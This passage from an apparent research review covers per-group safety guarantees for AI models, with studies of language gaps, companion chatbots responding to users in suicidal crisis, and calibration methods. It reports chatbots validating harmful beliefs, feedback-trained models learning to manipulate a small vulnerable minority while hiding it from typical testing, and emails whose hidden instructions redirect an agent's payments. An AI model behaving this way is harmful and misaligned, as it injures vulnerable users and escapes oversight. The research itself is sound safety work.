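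However, the design makes the cause of the gap hard to identify. The English requests were direct, while the others placed the same intent in a local setting, so both the language and the framing changed. The program that counted refusals also searched mainly for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance, as Faruna acknowledges. The results justify testing these languages properly, but they do not establish how large the gap is.

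Other attempts to separate the effect of local content from that of language have produced conflicting results. Lee and colleagues replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones while keeping the language fixed, and harm scores fell by about 4 points on average. They also cite two Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which locally adapted prompts drew more harmful answers than generic or translated ones. KSAFE-MM includes images and was built around harms specific to Korea, which could account for some of the difference.

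Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, written both as literal translations and in locally natural wording. They measured how far each version shifted the model's internal activations in the direction that they associate with refusal in English. For nearly every combination of model and language, the shift was less than 10% of the English one for both versions. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27% for both. In these small models, the language seems to matter more than local wording, but the measurements do not show how often the models would have given a harmful answer.

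#### Label quality

Automatic labels are often less reliable outside English. Lee and colleagues compared judge models with human annotators and found that most judges agreed with the annotators less on Korean responses than on English ones. Claude Opus 4.5's agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 for the original English prompts and 0.65 for their Korean translations. Labels are probably even less reliable in languages with much less online text than Korean.

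Few of the other studies checked their labels by language. Aziz and colleagues had people review 600 of their judge's decisions and found 92.5% agreement, but the judge tended to mislabel other responses as refusals, which would make models look safer than they are. Gaikwad relied on a classifier with 1 billion parameters, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba responses it labeled unsafe.

Poor labels would also weaken any guarantee for speakers of these languages, since it holds only relative to the labels in the calibration set.

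The MultiJail replication is the best evidence that models really differ, because it used the same prompts and languages for all of them and found gaps from −1.5 to 17.4 points. The four results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the choice of languages and measurements matters at least as much. For the strongest models of early 2026, the gap had nearly closed on translated prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. That result is weak evidence about the rarest languages or local harms, for which there is much less evidence on commercial models.

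### Users for whom the same answer is riskier

Harm can also concentrate when a model gives everyone the same answer, because the consequences can differ between groups. Advice to pay off a debt quickly might suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote six questions for each of eight themes, based on Reddit posts but without personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented client profiles with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and social isolation.

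OpenAI's o3, a language model, rated the safety of each response twice, first for a generic user and then for a particular client whose profile it was given. The scale ran from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Responses scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients. For medium-vulnerability clients, financial advice scored about the same as for a generic user, but health advice scored a point lower. For highly vulnerable clients, the same responses scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both fields and for all three models.

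Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They regard its direction as more reliable than the numbers, which depend on the judge model, its instructions and the scale. The low-vulnerability profiles did not lower the scores, so the judge was not simply marking responses down whenever it saw personal information. It might still have reacted to a profile full of misfortunes without considering whether the advice would make them worse. The profiles were also deliberately clear cases, three for each level and theme, rather than a sample of real users. A score of 3 out of 7 also doesn't measure how often people would come to harm.

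Telling a chatbot about the user's circumstances helped somewhat. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. With more context, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between judgments made with and without the full profile.

Results did not differ significantly between adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant and adding those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for finance questions. So the remaining gap probably does not come from users leaving out the facts that matter most, though people may disclose less in practice than they say they would.

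These results expose a problem with how developers label calibration data. If annotators see only the question and the answer, they will give the answer the same label whoever asked. If they mark financial advice as harmless because it would suit most people, the recorded loss is 0 for every user, including those the advice would hurt. A separate threshold for vulnerable users would not help, because it would be calibrated on the same labels. Developers would need labels that account for the user's circumstances, and therefore information about users that many services do not have.

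### Companion chatbots and users in crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight chatbots, in the versions publicly available between May and July 2026, on simulated users in suicidal crisis. A language model played six characters, among them two teenagers and an elderly widow, at two stages of crisis: thinking about suicide without a plan, and planning it. Each character had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot at each stage, for a total of 960.

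GPT-5.4 then judged the conversations and flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs, denying the risk or taking the place of professional care. The share of conversations with at least five flags was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. Among companionship apps, it was 76.7% for Replika and between 85.0% and 92.5% for three characters on Character.AI, with the highest rate for the character presented as a therapist. Even for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, nearly half of the conversations had at least one flag.

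A model could recognize a crisis and still respond unsafely. Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85.0% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. As the danger grew, the share of its conversations with five or more flags rose from 65% at the earlier stage to 100% at the planning stage. GPT-5.5's share fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Replika's average number of flags per conversation tripled, from 6.0 to 18.0.

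Flag rates also varied by character. With the teenagers at the earlier stage, companion apps averaged 10.6 flags per conversation and general-purpose models 4.2. With the widow at the planning stage, the averages were 29.2 and 7.7. Each combination of chatbot, character and stage had only ten conversations, so comparisons between individual characters are less certain than comparisons between products.

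The main weakness is the labels from the judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but their review did not test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the better-scoring products, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favor certain providers. They add that the judge may flag more when users speak more explicitly, which would exaggerate the increase at the planning stage. The simulated users reflected life in Singapore, including its languages and family settings, and may not behave like real users.

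The study had no comparison group of users not in crisis. It estimates how often these products respond harmfully to people in crisis, but not the ratio r_g/R, which would require the rate for all users.

A marginal guarantee could easily hold despite failures of this kind. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal crisis and 92.5% of these conversations go badly, those failures add 0.0925 percentage points to the overall harm rate, less than a tenth of what a 1% bound allows.

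### Differences between topics

Shah and colleagues tested whether, as we might expect, safety training protects users best on the most dangerous topics, and whether any weakness in a rare language is smaller on those topics. They classed 33 topics as safety-critical, controversial or neutral. The safety-critical ones included illegal activities and substance use.

For most models, the gap between high-resource languages and the five rarest ones was about the same in every topic class. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones, and for Mistral 7B it was 29.0 and 28.8. Sarvam-M had a larger gap on safety-critical topics (40.9 points) than on neutral ones (34.6), while Aya Expanse 8B had a somewhat smaller one (14.2 against 17.9).

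Shah and colleagues conclude that these models offer no special protection on dangerous topics in underrepresented languages. The figures fit that conclusion, but they are also consistent with the models having trouble understanding the text. A model that chose between the two replies at random would do so on every topic, including the dangerous ones.

The Korean tests showed more variation. Lee and colleagues found lower harm scores in Korean than in English in all four areas they examined, but the difference ranged from 7.9 points for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons to 12.9 points for leaks of sensitive information. A single figure for the effect of language would be misleading for some topics.

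Tests like these cannot show how much harm each topic causes in real use, because the researchers decide how many prompts each topic gets. A moderate failure rate on a popular topic can cause more harm than a high one on a topic that hardly anyone raises.

To measure this, researchers need records of real conversations. Kempermann and colleagues note that users sometimes donate their conversations, but that these may not be representative. They suggest the European Union's Digital Services Act could help. If regulators designated ChatGPT or a similar service as a very large online search engine, vetted researchers could request data on individual interactions, and the company would have to assess serious risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

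### How training on user feedback can target a minority

Liao and colleagues could not determine whether the failures of companion apps came from training, from the developers' instructions to the model or from other features of the product. However, experiments with simulated users have shown that training alone can concentrate harm on a small group.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The settings resembled ordinary chatbot uses, such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some users gave high ratings to manipulative or deceptive replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

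A simple calculation shows why. Let v be the share of vulnerable users. Suppose that a manipulative reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by G and lowers anyone else's by L. If the model manipulates everyone, the average rating changes by

vG − (1−v)L.

If 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, manipulating everyone raises the average rating only if vulnerable users' ratings rise by more than 49 times as much as other users' ratings fall, so training would usually discourage it. But if the model can identify vulnerable users from their conversations, it can manipulate only them. The average rating then rises by 2% of the vulnerable users' gain, and it would still rise if the group were smaller.

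A model can raise its average rating by manipulating vulnerable users even if it identifies them imperfectly. Suppose a share v of users are vulnerable, and the model manipulates all of them, plus a share f of the other users whom it mistakes for vulnerable. If manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by G and lowers another user's by L, the average rises when vG > (1−v)fL. With v = 2% and f = 1%, G only has to exceed about half of L. The loss from manipulating the wrong users shrinks as the model gets better at telling users apart. A smaller vulnerable group provides fewer examples, which may slow learning but does not remove the incentive to manipulate.

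Here training rewards the model for treating the affected group worse. The average rating goes up as a result, so a developer who uses it to monitor quality would see an improvement. The language gap has a different cause, which is that too little of the training covered the affected group.

Such behavior is also hard to find with ordinary testing. If vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 conversations will include none of theirs about 13% of the time. A tester who writes like a typical user would see only the model's normal behavior, no matter how many conversations they had.

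Williams and colleagues tried two remedies: further safety training, and using another language model to filter out problematic replies during training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

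## Guarantees for groups named in advance

If one language or one kind of user has a much higher harm rate than the rest, the most direct remedy is to give that group a bound of its own. A group-conditional guarantee does this for every group on a list that the developer fixes in advance. It replaces the single condition Σ π_g · r_g ≤ α with one condition per group:

r_g ≤ α for every group g on the list.

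The simplest list is a partition, in which each query belongs to exactly one group, such as its language.

### Calibrating each group separately

If every query belongs to exactly one group, a developer can run split conformal prediction separately on each group's calibration examples. A new query then gets its own group's threshold. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction.

The proof, set out in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), applies the earlier rank argument to one group at a time. If all the data are exchangeable, a new query is exchangeable with the n calibration examples in its own group. Without ties, coverage within the group is therefore k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the rank of the threshold. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* proves the corresponding result for graded losses and allows a different α for each group.

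In the earlier example with exponential scores, separate calibration lowers the failure rate from 60% to 1% in the rare language and raises it from 0.70% to 1% elsewhere.

Groups can also depend on the true answer, which the developer doesn't know for a new query. A hospital might want 90% coverage both for patients who have a disease and for those who don't. In the version Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the system works out, for each possible label, which group the patient would belong to if that label were correct, and applies that group's threshold to the label.

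### How many examples a group needs

The formula k/(n+1) sets a minimum size for each group. At α = 0.05, a group needs at least 19 calibration examples to have a finite threshold. With fewer, a safety filter has to withhold every answer. If the developer instead uses the highest available score as the threshold, coverage is n/(n+1), so nine examples would give 90% coverage instead of 95%.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* proves that no deterministic rule that uses only the group's own examples can avoid this limit. Suppose that when a group's n calibration examples are harmless at every setting of the filter, the rule chooses a setting looser than the strictest one. If n such examples are shuffled with one that is harmful at the chosen setting, the harmful example is the new query with probability 1/(n+1). The calibration examples are then all harmless, so the rule chooses the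 looser setting and lets the harm through. Its expected loss is therefore at least 1/(n+1), which is more than α if n+1 is less than 1/α.

At α = 1%, then, a group with fewer than 99 calibration examples must get the strictest setting even if none of them shows harm. The proof does not cover rules that also use examples from other groups, but those examples help only if the groups are similar enough.

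A group that meets the minimum size can still have an unreliable threshold. With 19 examples and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score. It gives coverage below 90% for 13.5% of calibration sets (0.9^19). *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that separate calibration has high variance when groups are numerous or small. The groups in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* had between 32 and 355 calibration examples. At a 90% target, the standard deviation in coverage, calculated from the Beta distribution, is 4.9 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.6 for the largest.

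### Certifying many groups at once

A guarantee about the thresholds actually in use, and not their average over calibration sets, requires more data. If a group's true harm rate is α, the chance that n independent examples contain no failures is (1−α)^n. The developer wants this chance to be at most η, so a certificate based on zero failures needs

n ≥ ln(η)/ln(1−α).

The table gives the resulting minimum for each group with η = 0.05, next to the minimum for a bound on the expected rate alone.

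| Harm rate to certify | Expected-rate bound | High-probability bound, one group | High-probability bound, each of 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 7,598 |

These minimums are enough only for groups whose true harm rate is well below the limit. With 299 examples, a group with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would show no failures only 22% of the time, and a group with a rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time. If any failures appeared, the developer would have to collect more data or tighten the group's filter.

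The last column corrects for testing many groups. If 100 groups all had harm rates just above the limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five would receive false certificates. If the groups' results were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides η by the number of groups, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%, whether or not the groups are independent. Bounds on the expected rate need no such correction because they all hold at once, but some of the 100 groups will still have unlucky calibration sets.

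The number of labelled examples needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It rises from 299 for one group to 757 for each of 100 groups, but the total is then 75,700. A random sample would need about 151,000 conversations to include 757 in a language that makes up 0.5% of traffic. Developers can reduce that number by deliberately collecting more examples in that language, since separate calibration does not require groups to appear in their natural proportions.

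### Small groups in Alzheimer's forecasts

In an audit published in August 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested common and separate thresholds on forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers and cognitive scores. They used two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, and put a band around each forecast for 12, 24 and 48 months ahead. For attributes such as age, genetic risk and severity of symptoms, they chose the group at highest risk before looking at its coverage. The two cohorts had 17 such groups in total, which made 68 combinations with two forecasting models and two coverage targets.

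A standard method left the high-risk group more than one percentage point short of its target in 57 of the 68 combinations, while average coverage held. The abstract attributes all 57 to the common threshold, but Zhong and colleagues also report that the common threshold fell short for 44% of high-risk groups and separate calibration for 71%. These shares are about 30 and 48 of the 68, so the 57 probably includes every combination in which at least one method failed.

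With a common threshold, clinical high-risk groups fell short of the target by an average of 6.1 points. Demographic groups met the target on average, but people aged 80 and over fell short by about 5 points.

Separate calibration made several small groups much worse off. The table shows coverage in the 400-person cohort for one of the forecasting models, against a target of 95%.

| High-risk group | Test visits | Common threshold | Separate thresholds | Repaired method |
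|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 gene variant | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Low score on a cognitive test | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Score above 4 on a dementia severity scale | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagnosis of Alzheimer's | 55 | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% |
| Non-White | 81 | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |

The textbook method would have produced infinitely wide bands for groups below the minimum size. These are useless to a clinician, so Zhong and colleagues used the highest observed score instead and gave up the guarantee for those groups. Judging by the number of test visits, each threshold for people with two copies of APOE4 was based on about three calibration visits. Three visits give average coverage of only 75%, and chance variation can push it lower. Across 1,346 calibration sets for one model and cohort, average coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of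 k/(n+1).

The repair keeps separate thresholds but bases each one on more data. Zhong and colleagues trained the forecasting model ten times, leaving out some of the people each time, so that every person could be scored by a model trained without their data. They then combined the scores within each group, which raised the typical calibration set for a group and forecast date from about 17 visits to about 78. They also made the common threshold the minimum for every group, which can widen a group's band but never narrow it. A group with unusually large errors keeps its own higher threshold.

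On average, the repair raised coverage of high-risk groups by 4.3 points compared with the common threshold. The clear gain in the table is for patients who scored above 4 on the dementia scale. The repair covered 38 of their 40 visits, while the common threshold covered 35. For people with two copies of APOE4, the repair covered 42 of 45 visits, one fewer than the common threshold, so it mainly restored coverage that separate calibration had lost.

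Reusing the data also lowers the guaranteed average coverage from 1−α to slightly less than 1−2α, or from 95% to about 90%, although measured coverage was higher. For APOE4 carriers with a dementia score above 4, who had about 12 calibration visits even after pooling, measured coverage stayed near 91%.

### Deferrals and empty sets in heart screening

Even with plenty of data, separate calibration can change what each group receives. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict whether each had ever had a heart attack. The system could return "yes", "no" or both, and it deferred the case to a clinician when it returned both. They set a coverage target of 90% and used separate thresholds for combinations of sex and age.

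| | Ages 18–39 | Ages 40–59 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, common threshold | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| Coverage, separate thresholds | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Deferred, common threshold | 3.5% | 29.5% | 58.6% |
| Deferred, separate thresholds | 0% | 9.2% | 71.2% |
| Empty sets, separate thresholds | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |

The common threshold gave the weakest protection to the oldest people, who were at the highest risk. Separate thresholds corrected their coverage by deferring more of their cases.

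Separate calibration caused a different problem for the youngest people. The model was right about nearly all of them, so returning one label each would have given coverage far above 90%. To bring coverage down to the target, the method set a threshold so strict that neither label passed it for 9.5% of them, and these people got no answer. A guarantee of at least 90% doesn't require lowering coverage, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept the common threshold for ages 18 to 39 and used separate ones for everyone else. This hybrid did better than either method alone under every weighting of penalties they tried. The floor in the Alzheimer's study is based on the same reasoning, but applied here it would also have kept the common threshold for ages 40 to 59.

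The choice of groups mattered as much as the method, because the guarantee covered only the groups named in advance. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues calibrated separately by sex but not by age, coverage reached 90% for both men and women but stayed at 82% for people aged 60 and over.

A deferral also counts as a success for coverage, because a set with both labels always contains the right one. Under the common threshold, 44% of the definite answers given to the oldest group were wrong. Separate calibration reduced this to about 34%, still far above the 10% a reader might expect from a 90% guarantee.

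### A tree of groups for language models

A small group that has no usable threshold of its own can share one with a larger group. In July 2026, Salem and colleagues developed a method for doing this with language models that can decline to answer. They arrange the groups in a tree, with all queries at the root, subjects below it and levels of difficulty within each subject. Where possible, they use a Clopper-Pearson bound to certify a separate confidence threshold for each node. A query starts at the most specific node. If that node has no certified threshold, or the model isn't confident enough to meet it, the query moves up to the next node. The system abstains if the query meets no threshold on the way up, including at the root.

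Finer nodes answer the easier queries, so the queries that move up are harder than average. A threshold calibrated on all the queries that belong to a node would be too loose for the ones that reach it. To avoid this, Salem and colleagues calibrate each node only on the queries that finer nodes leave unanswered.

They also apply the Bonferroni correction across nodes. With five nodes and η = 0.05, each node gets 0.01. To certify an error rate of 10%, a node then needs at least 44 answered calibration questions with no errors, compared with 29 without the correction.

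The main test used ARC, a set of 1,172 school science questions. All the questions were on one subject, so difficulty was the only real way to divide them. The table compares the tree with a single threshold when the mix of questions stayed the same. The error rates are averages over answered questions, with a limit of 10%.

| Model | Participation, single threshold | Participation, tree | Error rate, single threshold | Error rate, tree |
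|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

With the tree, the overall error rate never exceeded 10% in 500 trials for Qwen or Llama, whereas with the single threshold it did so in 11% of trials for Qwen and 9% for Llama. The tree also lowered participation by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. The Bonferroni correction accounted for about 11 of Qwen's 37 points, and calibrating on leftover questions accounted for most of the rest. The error rates ended up so far below 10% that much of this abstention wasn't needed to meet the limit.

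The method was of little use on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with 57 subjects and ten options per question. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong when they could not abstain, and with the method they abstained on almost every question. Llama answered only about 2.7% of the questions, and its worst group still exceeded the error limit by 1.4 points.

#### Overall errors and group errors

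With a single threshold, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials after the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a failure of the per-group limit, but they define a violation by the error rate over all answered questions. Under a single threshold, the error rate in the most affected difficulty group exceeded 10% more often, in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix.

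Most of that difference disappeared when the single threshold was strict enough that the model answered as few questions as it did with the tree. With the original mix, Qwen's most affected group then exceeded the limit in 1% of trials under either method. The tree did noticeably better only for Gemma, and only with the changed mix (5.4% against 8.6%).

This comparison is less informative about other kinds of groups, because Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score. The "hard" questions were the third with the lowest confidence, so a single threshold that answers only the most confident 48% of questions automatically excludes nearly all of them. Making that single threshold stricter would not necessarily protect speakers of a language in which the model is confidently wrong.

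#### The proved and deployed versions

Salem and colleagues prove the guarantee for a version that divides the calibration data by level of the tree, so the thresholds at finer levels don't depend on the data used for coarser ones. Their main experiments use a different version, which uses all the data at every level. This gives each node more examples, but the same data then determine both the finer thresholds and which questions are left over.

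For this version, they prove a weaker bound with an extra error term for each node. The term is the probability that including the new question in the calibration data would change the decision to answer it. They estimated it at under 1% on average but up to 34% in the worst case on ARC. With five nodes, that worst case would push the bound on the failure probability above 100%, so it would guarantee nothing. In practice, they found no significant difference in safety between the versions, and dividing the data lowered participation on ARC by only 0.6 to 5.5 points.

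Even the fully proved version bounds the error rate only among the questions that each node answers, not for every named group. If a small language has too few examples for its own threshold, all its questions move up to a node shared with other languages. The bound there applies only to the average, so errors can again concentrate in the small language.

### Groups within an agent's action

The groups on the list can also be parts of an action. When an AI agent pays an invoice, for example, it sends a payment tool a command with separate fields for the account and the amount. An attacker may hide instructions in an email so that the agent pays a different account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of such commands by role, including target (such as a recipient or an account), credential and content. Text from an email may reasonably influence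 the content of a reply but should not determine where money goes.

Their system scores each field by how closely it resembles untrusted text, such as an email, compared with the user's request. It allows the field if the score is low enough. A failure occurs when the system allows a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes. Each role has its own limit on failures and its own score threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold from earlier fields with that role.

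Targets made up about 12% of fields, so a 1% limit on the average failure rate over all fields would permit failures in about 8% of targets. In a test with GPT-4o and a 10% limit, a shared threshold let through failures in 10.5% of target fields, while separate thresholds let through none. On a second benchmark, a shared threshold kept the overall failure rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

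Credentials were too rare to have their own threshold. The calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, and the smallest failure-rate limit that n fields can support is 1/(n+1). All six models together had only about 91 credential fields, and a high-probability certificate at 1% needs about 300. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential failures, but the 1% guarantee covers only the pooled average. If credentials made up a tenth of the pool, their failure rate could be as high as 10% without violating the guarantee.

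Separate thresholds also reduced task completion. The agents completed 35.1% of their tasks without any defense. When the system rejected every command with a suspicious field, they completed 27.4% with a common threshold and 9.9% with separate ones. With separate thresholds, restoring suspicious fields to trusted values instead of rejecting the command raised completion to 25.2%. These estimates come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not try another approach.

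When Rahman and colleagues transferred the separate thresholds to eight new combinations of attacks and models, the thresholds met a 2% limit for targets in every case, although the formal guarantee no longer applied. Fixed thresholds for each role did equally well, so the benefit came from separating the roles rather than from conformal calibration. The method depends on assigning roles correctly. The failure rate for targets was 1.9% when 10% of the role labels were wrong, and 4.5% when 30% were wrong.

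A bound for each role still averages attacked fields together with fields that nobody attacked. In these tests, attackers had attacked 85% to 94% of the target fields, so the average was close to the success rate of attacks. If only 1% of target fields were attacked in real use, every attack could succeed without exceeding a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which would bound the success rate of attacks however rare they were. Each role would then need enough attack examples to meet the same minimum sample sizes.

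## The impossibility of a guarantee for every single query

Separate thresholds protect only the groups they are set for, and any of those groups can contain a smaller one that does much worse. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calibrated a spam classifier to a 5% error rate. Over eight random splits of the data, its error rate averaged 2.9% on messages with many dollar signs and 6.7% on messages with few. A developer could calibrate the two kinds of message separately, then divide each kind again by length or topic, and so on until each message was its own group.

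The limit of this process is a pointwise guarantee, which bounds the harm rate for every single query. For a method that returns prediction sets, the condition is

P(the set contains the true outcome | the query is x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

This probability still averages over calibration samples and the possible outcomes for query x, but no longer over queries. A distribution-free version must hold for every possible distribution of the data and for all queries except a set with zero total probability.

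Vovk's paper and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, by Lei and Wasserman (2012), prove that no useful method can have a distribution-free guarantee for every single query. If a method with this guarantee predicts a number by returning an interval, then at almost every query that has zero probability of recurring, the interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1−α, so its expected length is infinite. If the method returns a set of labels, every label, right or wrong, is in the set with probability at least 1−α at almost every such query.

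### The proof

The proof compares the true distribution P with an altered distribution Q that the data cannot rule out.

1. Take a small region of queries around x, so small that the calibration examples will probably all miss it. If the region receives one query in 100,000, then 1,000 examples all miss it 99% of the time.
2. Let Q be identical to P outside the region. Inside it, spread the outcomes evenly over an enormous range or, for a method that returns labels, give every query the same label y.
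3. The two distributions produce different calibration data only when an example lands in the region, which happens at most 1% of the time. Whatever the method does at x under Q, it therefore does under P with almost the same probability.
4. The guarantee must also hold under Q. There, the set has to contain y, or the interval has to span most of the enormous range, with probability close to 1−α or higher.
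5. The same must then be true under P, apart from the 1%. Shrinking the region removes the 1%, and widening the range rules out every finite length.

The method fails because we have no evidence about x itself, and evidence about other queries is relevant only if we assume they resemble x. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same limit by rewriting pointwise coverage as average coverage over a different family of distributions and then applying a classical result about statistical tests.

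The figure 1−α can't be improved, because a method that returns all the labels with probability 1−α, and none otherwise, satisfies the pointwise guarantee exactly without looking at the data.

### From prediction sets to filters

With two labels and α = 10%, each label must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so both are in it at least 80% of the time. A screening system like the one for heart attacks, which defers to a clinician when it returns both labels, would have to defer on at least 80% of patients whose combination of features does not recur.

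A similar argument applies to a safety filter, which releases or withholds an answer instead of returning a set. Let Q make every answer in the small region harmful. If we count harm per query received, a pointwise bound of α means that under Q the filter can release an answer there with probability at most α. Since the filter can't distinguish Q from P, the same limit applies under P. With α = 1%, it has to withhold at least 99% of answers to queries that do not recur, even if every answer is harmless, so it does no better than a filter that releases 1% of answers at random.

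The result is stricter if we count harm per answer released. Under Q, any answer released in the region is certain to be harmful, so the filter must never release one. Under P, it must therefore withhold every answer to a query that does not recur.

### Every set of queries above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues asked whether useful methods could meet a weaker requirement. Instead of coverage for every single query, they required coverage of at least 1−α within every set that makes up at least a share δ of queries. Predictions could still be poor for a rare group of patients, but not for any group with a share of δ or more.

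A strict enough average guarantee already provides this. By the inequality r_g ≤ α/π_g, a method that misses at most a share αδ of all outcomes misses at most a share α of the outcomes in any set containing a share δ of them. For example, to guarantee 95% coverage in every set containing 10% of outcomes (α = 5%, δ = 10%), average coverage must be at least 99.5%. The table shows the consequences for a prediction whose errors are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere.

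| Smallest protected share δ | Average coverage required | Half-width of interval (standard deviations) | Minimum calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.96 | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 2.81 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 3.48 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 4.06 | 19,999 |

Barber and colleagues call this a trivial solution, because it ignores the groups and makes every interval wider. Their main theorem proves that essentially nothing does better. Let L(1−β) be the smallest average length that intervals with average coverage 1−β could have if the method knew the true distribution. When no query recurs, any method that protects every set of share δ has an expected length of at least

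the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1−α)/(1−cα) · L(1−cαδ).

At c = 1, this is L(1−αδ), the length of the trivial solution. Smaller values of c correspond to methods that use even wider intervals but sometimes randomly return nothing. For the normal errors in the table, c = 1 gives the minimum, so no method can have shorter intervals on average than those listed.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose the sets. It uses a large pool of examples drawn from P, in which every query appears once with one outcome. If a new distribution draws only from this pool, the n examples given to a method look almost the same as n examples from P. But each query in the pool determines its outcome, so choosing any set of outcomes also chooses a set of queries. One such set contains the queries with the most extreme outcomes. If these queries make up 10% of the pool, the method must still cover 95% of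 their outcomes, so it can miss only 0.5% of all outcomes.

The corresponding set for a safety filter contains the queries whose answers turn out to be harmful. Suppose α = 1% and δ = 0.5%, the share of the rare language in the traffic example. If at most 0.5% of answers would be harmful without a filter, the filter must reduce the overall harm rate to 0.005%. That is 50 failures in a million conversations, compared with the 10,000 that a marginal bound of 1% allows. If more than 0.5% would be harmful, the filter must withhold at least 99% of the harmful answers.

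In the normal example, protecting every tenth of the population makes intervals 43% longer, which might be acceptable. The tradeoff is worse when errors have a heavier tail, or when a filter's score poorly separates harmful from harmless answers.

### Restricting the sets: VC dimension

Few people would ask for a guarantee for a group made up only of the queries that went wrong. Barber and colleagues therefore studied guarantees for a restricted collection of groups and found that the collection's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension largely determines what is possible.

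The VC dimension of a collection of sets measures how freely the sets can divide points. It is the largest number of points the collection can shatter, meaning that for every subset of those points, some set in the collection contains that subset and none of the other points. On a flat surface, the regions on either side of a straight line can shatter three points that form a triangle, but no four points, so their VC dimension is 3. With d features instead of two, it is d+1. If every query belongs to exactly one language in a list, the VC dimension of the list is 1. The list can't shatter two queries because if one language contained both, no language could contain only one of them.

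If almost every set of 2n+2 points can be shattered, where n is the number of labelled examples, the lower bound for arbitrary sets applies in full, so restricting the sets gains nothing. The number 2n+2 comes from the pool in the earlier proof. A method sees n examples and one new query, so the pool needs n+1 points inside the troublesome set and n+1 outside it, and some set in the collection must separate the two groups. This version of the theorem applies to methods whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For methods that guarantee coverage only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues could prove it only when the dimension is far above n².

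At the other extreme, if the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n), a modified form of split conformal prediction protects every set in the collection with intervals close to the best the method's design allows. If the underlying predictions are also accurate and the errors have the same distribution everywhere, they are close to the shortest intervals possible.

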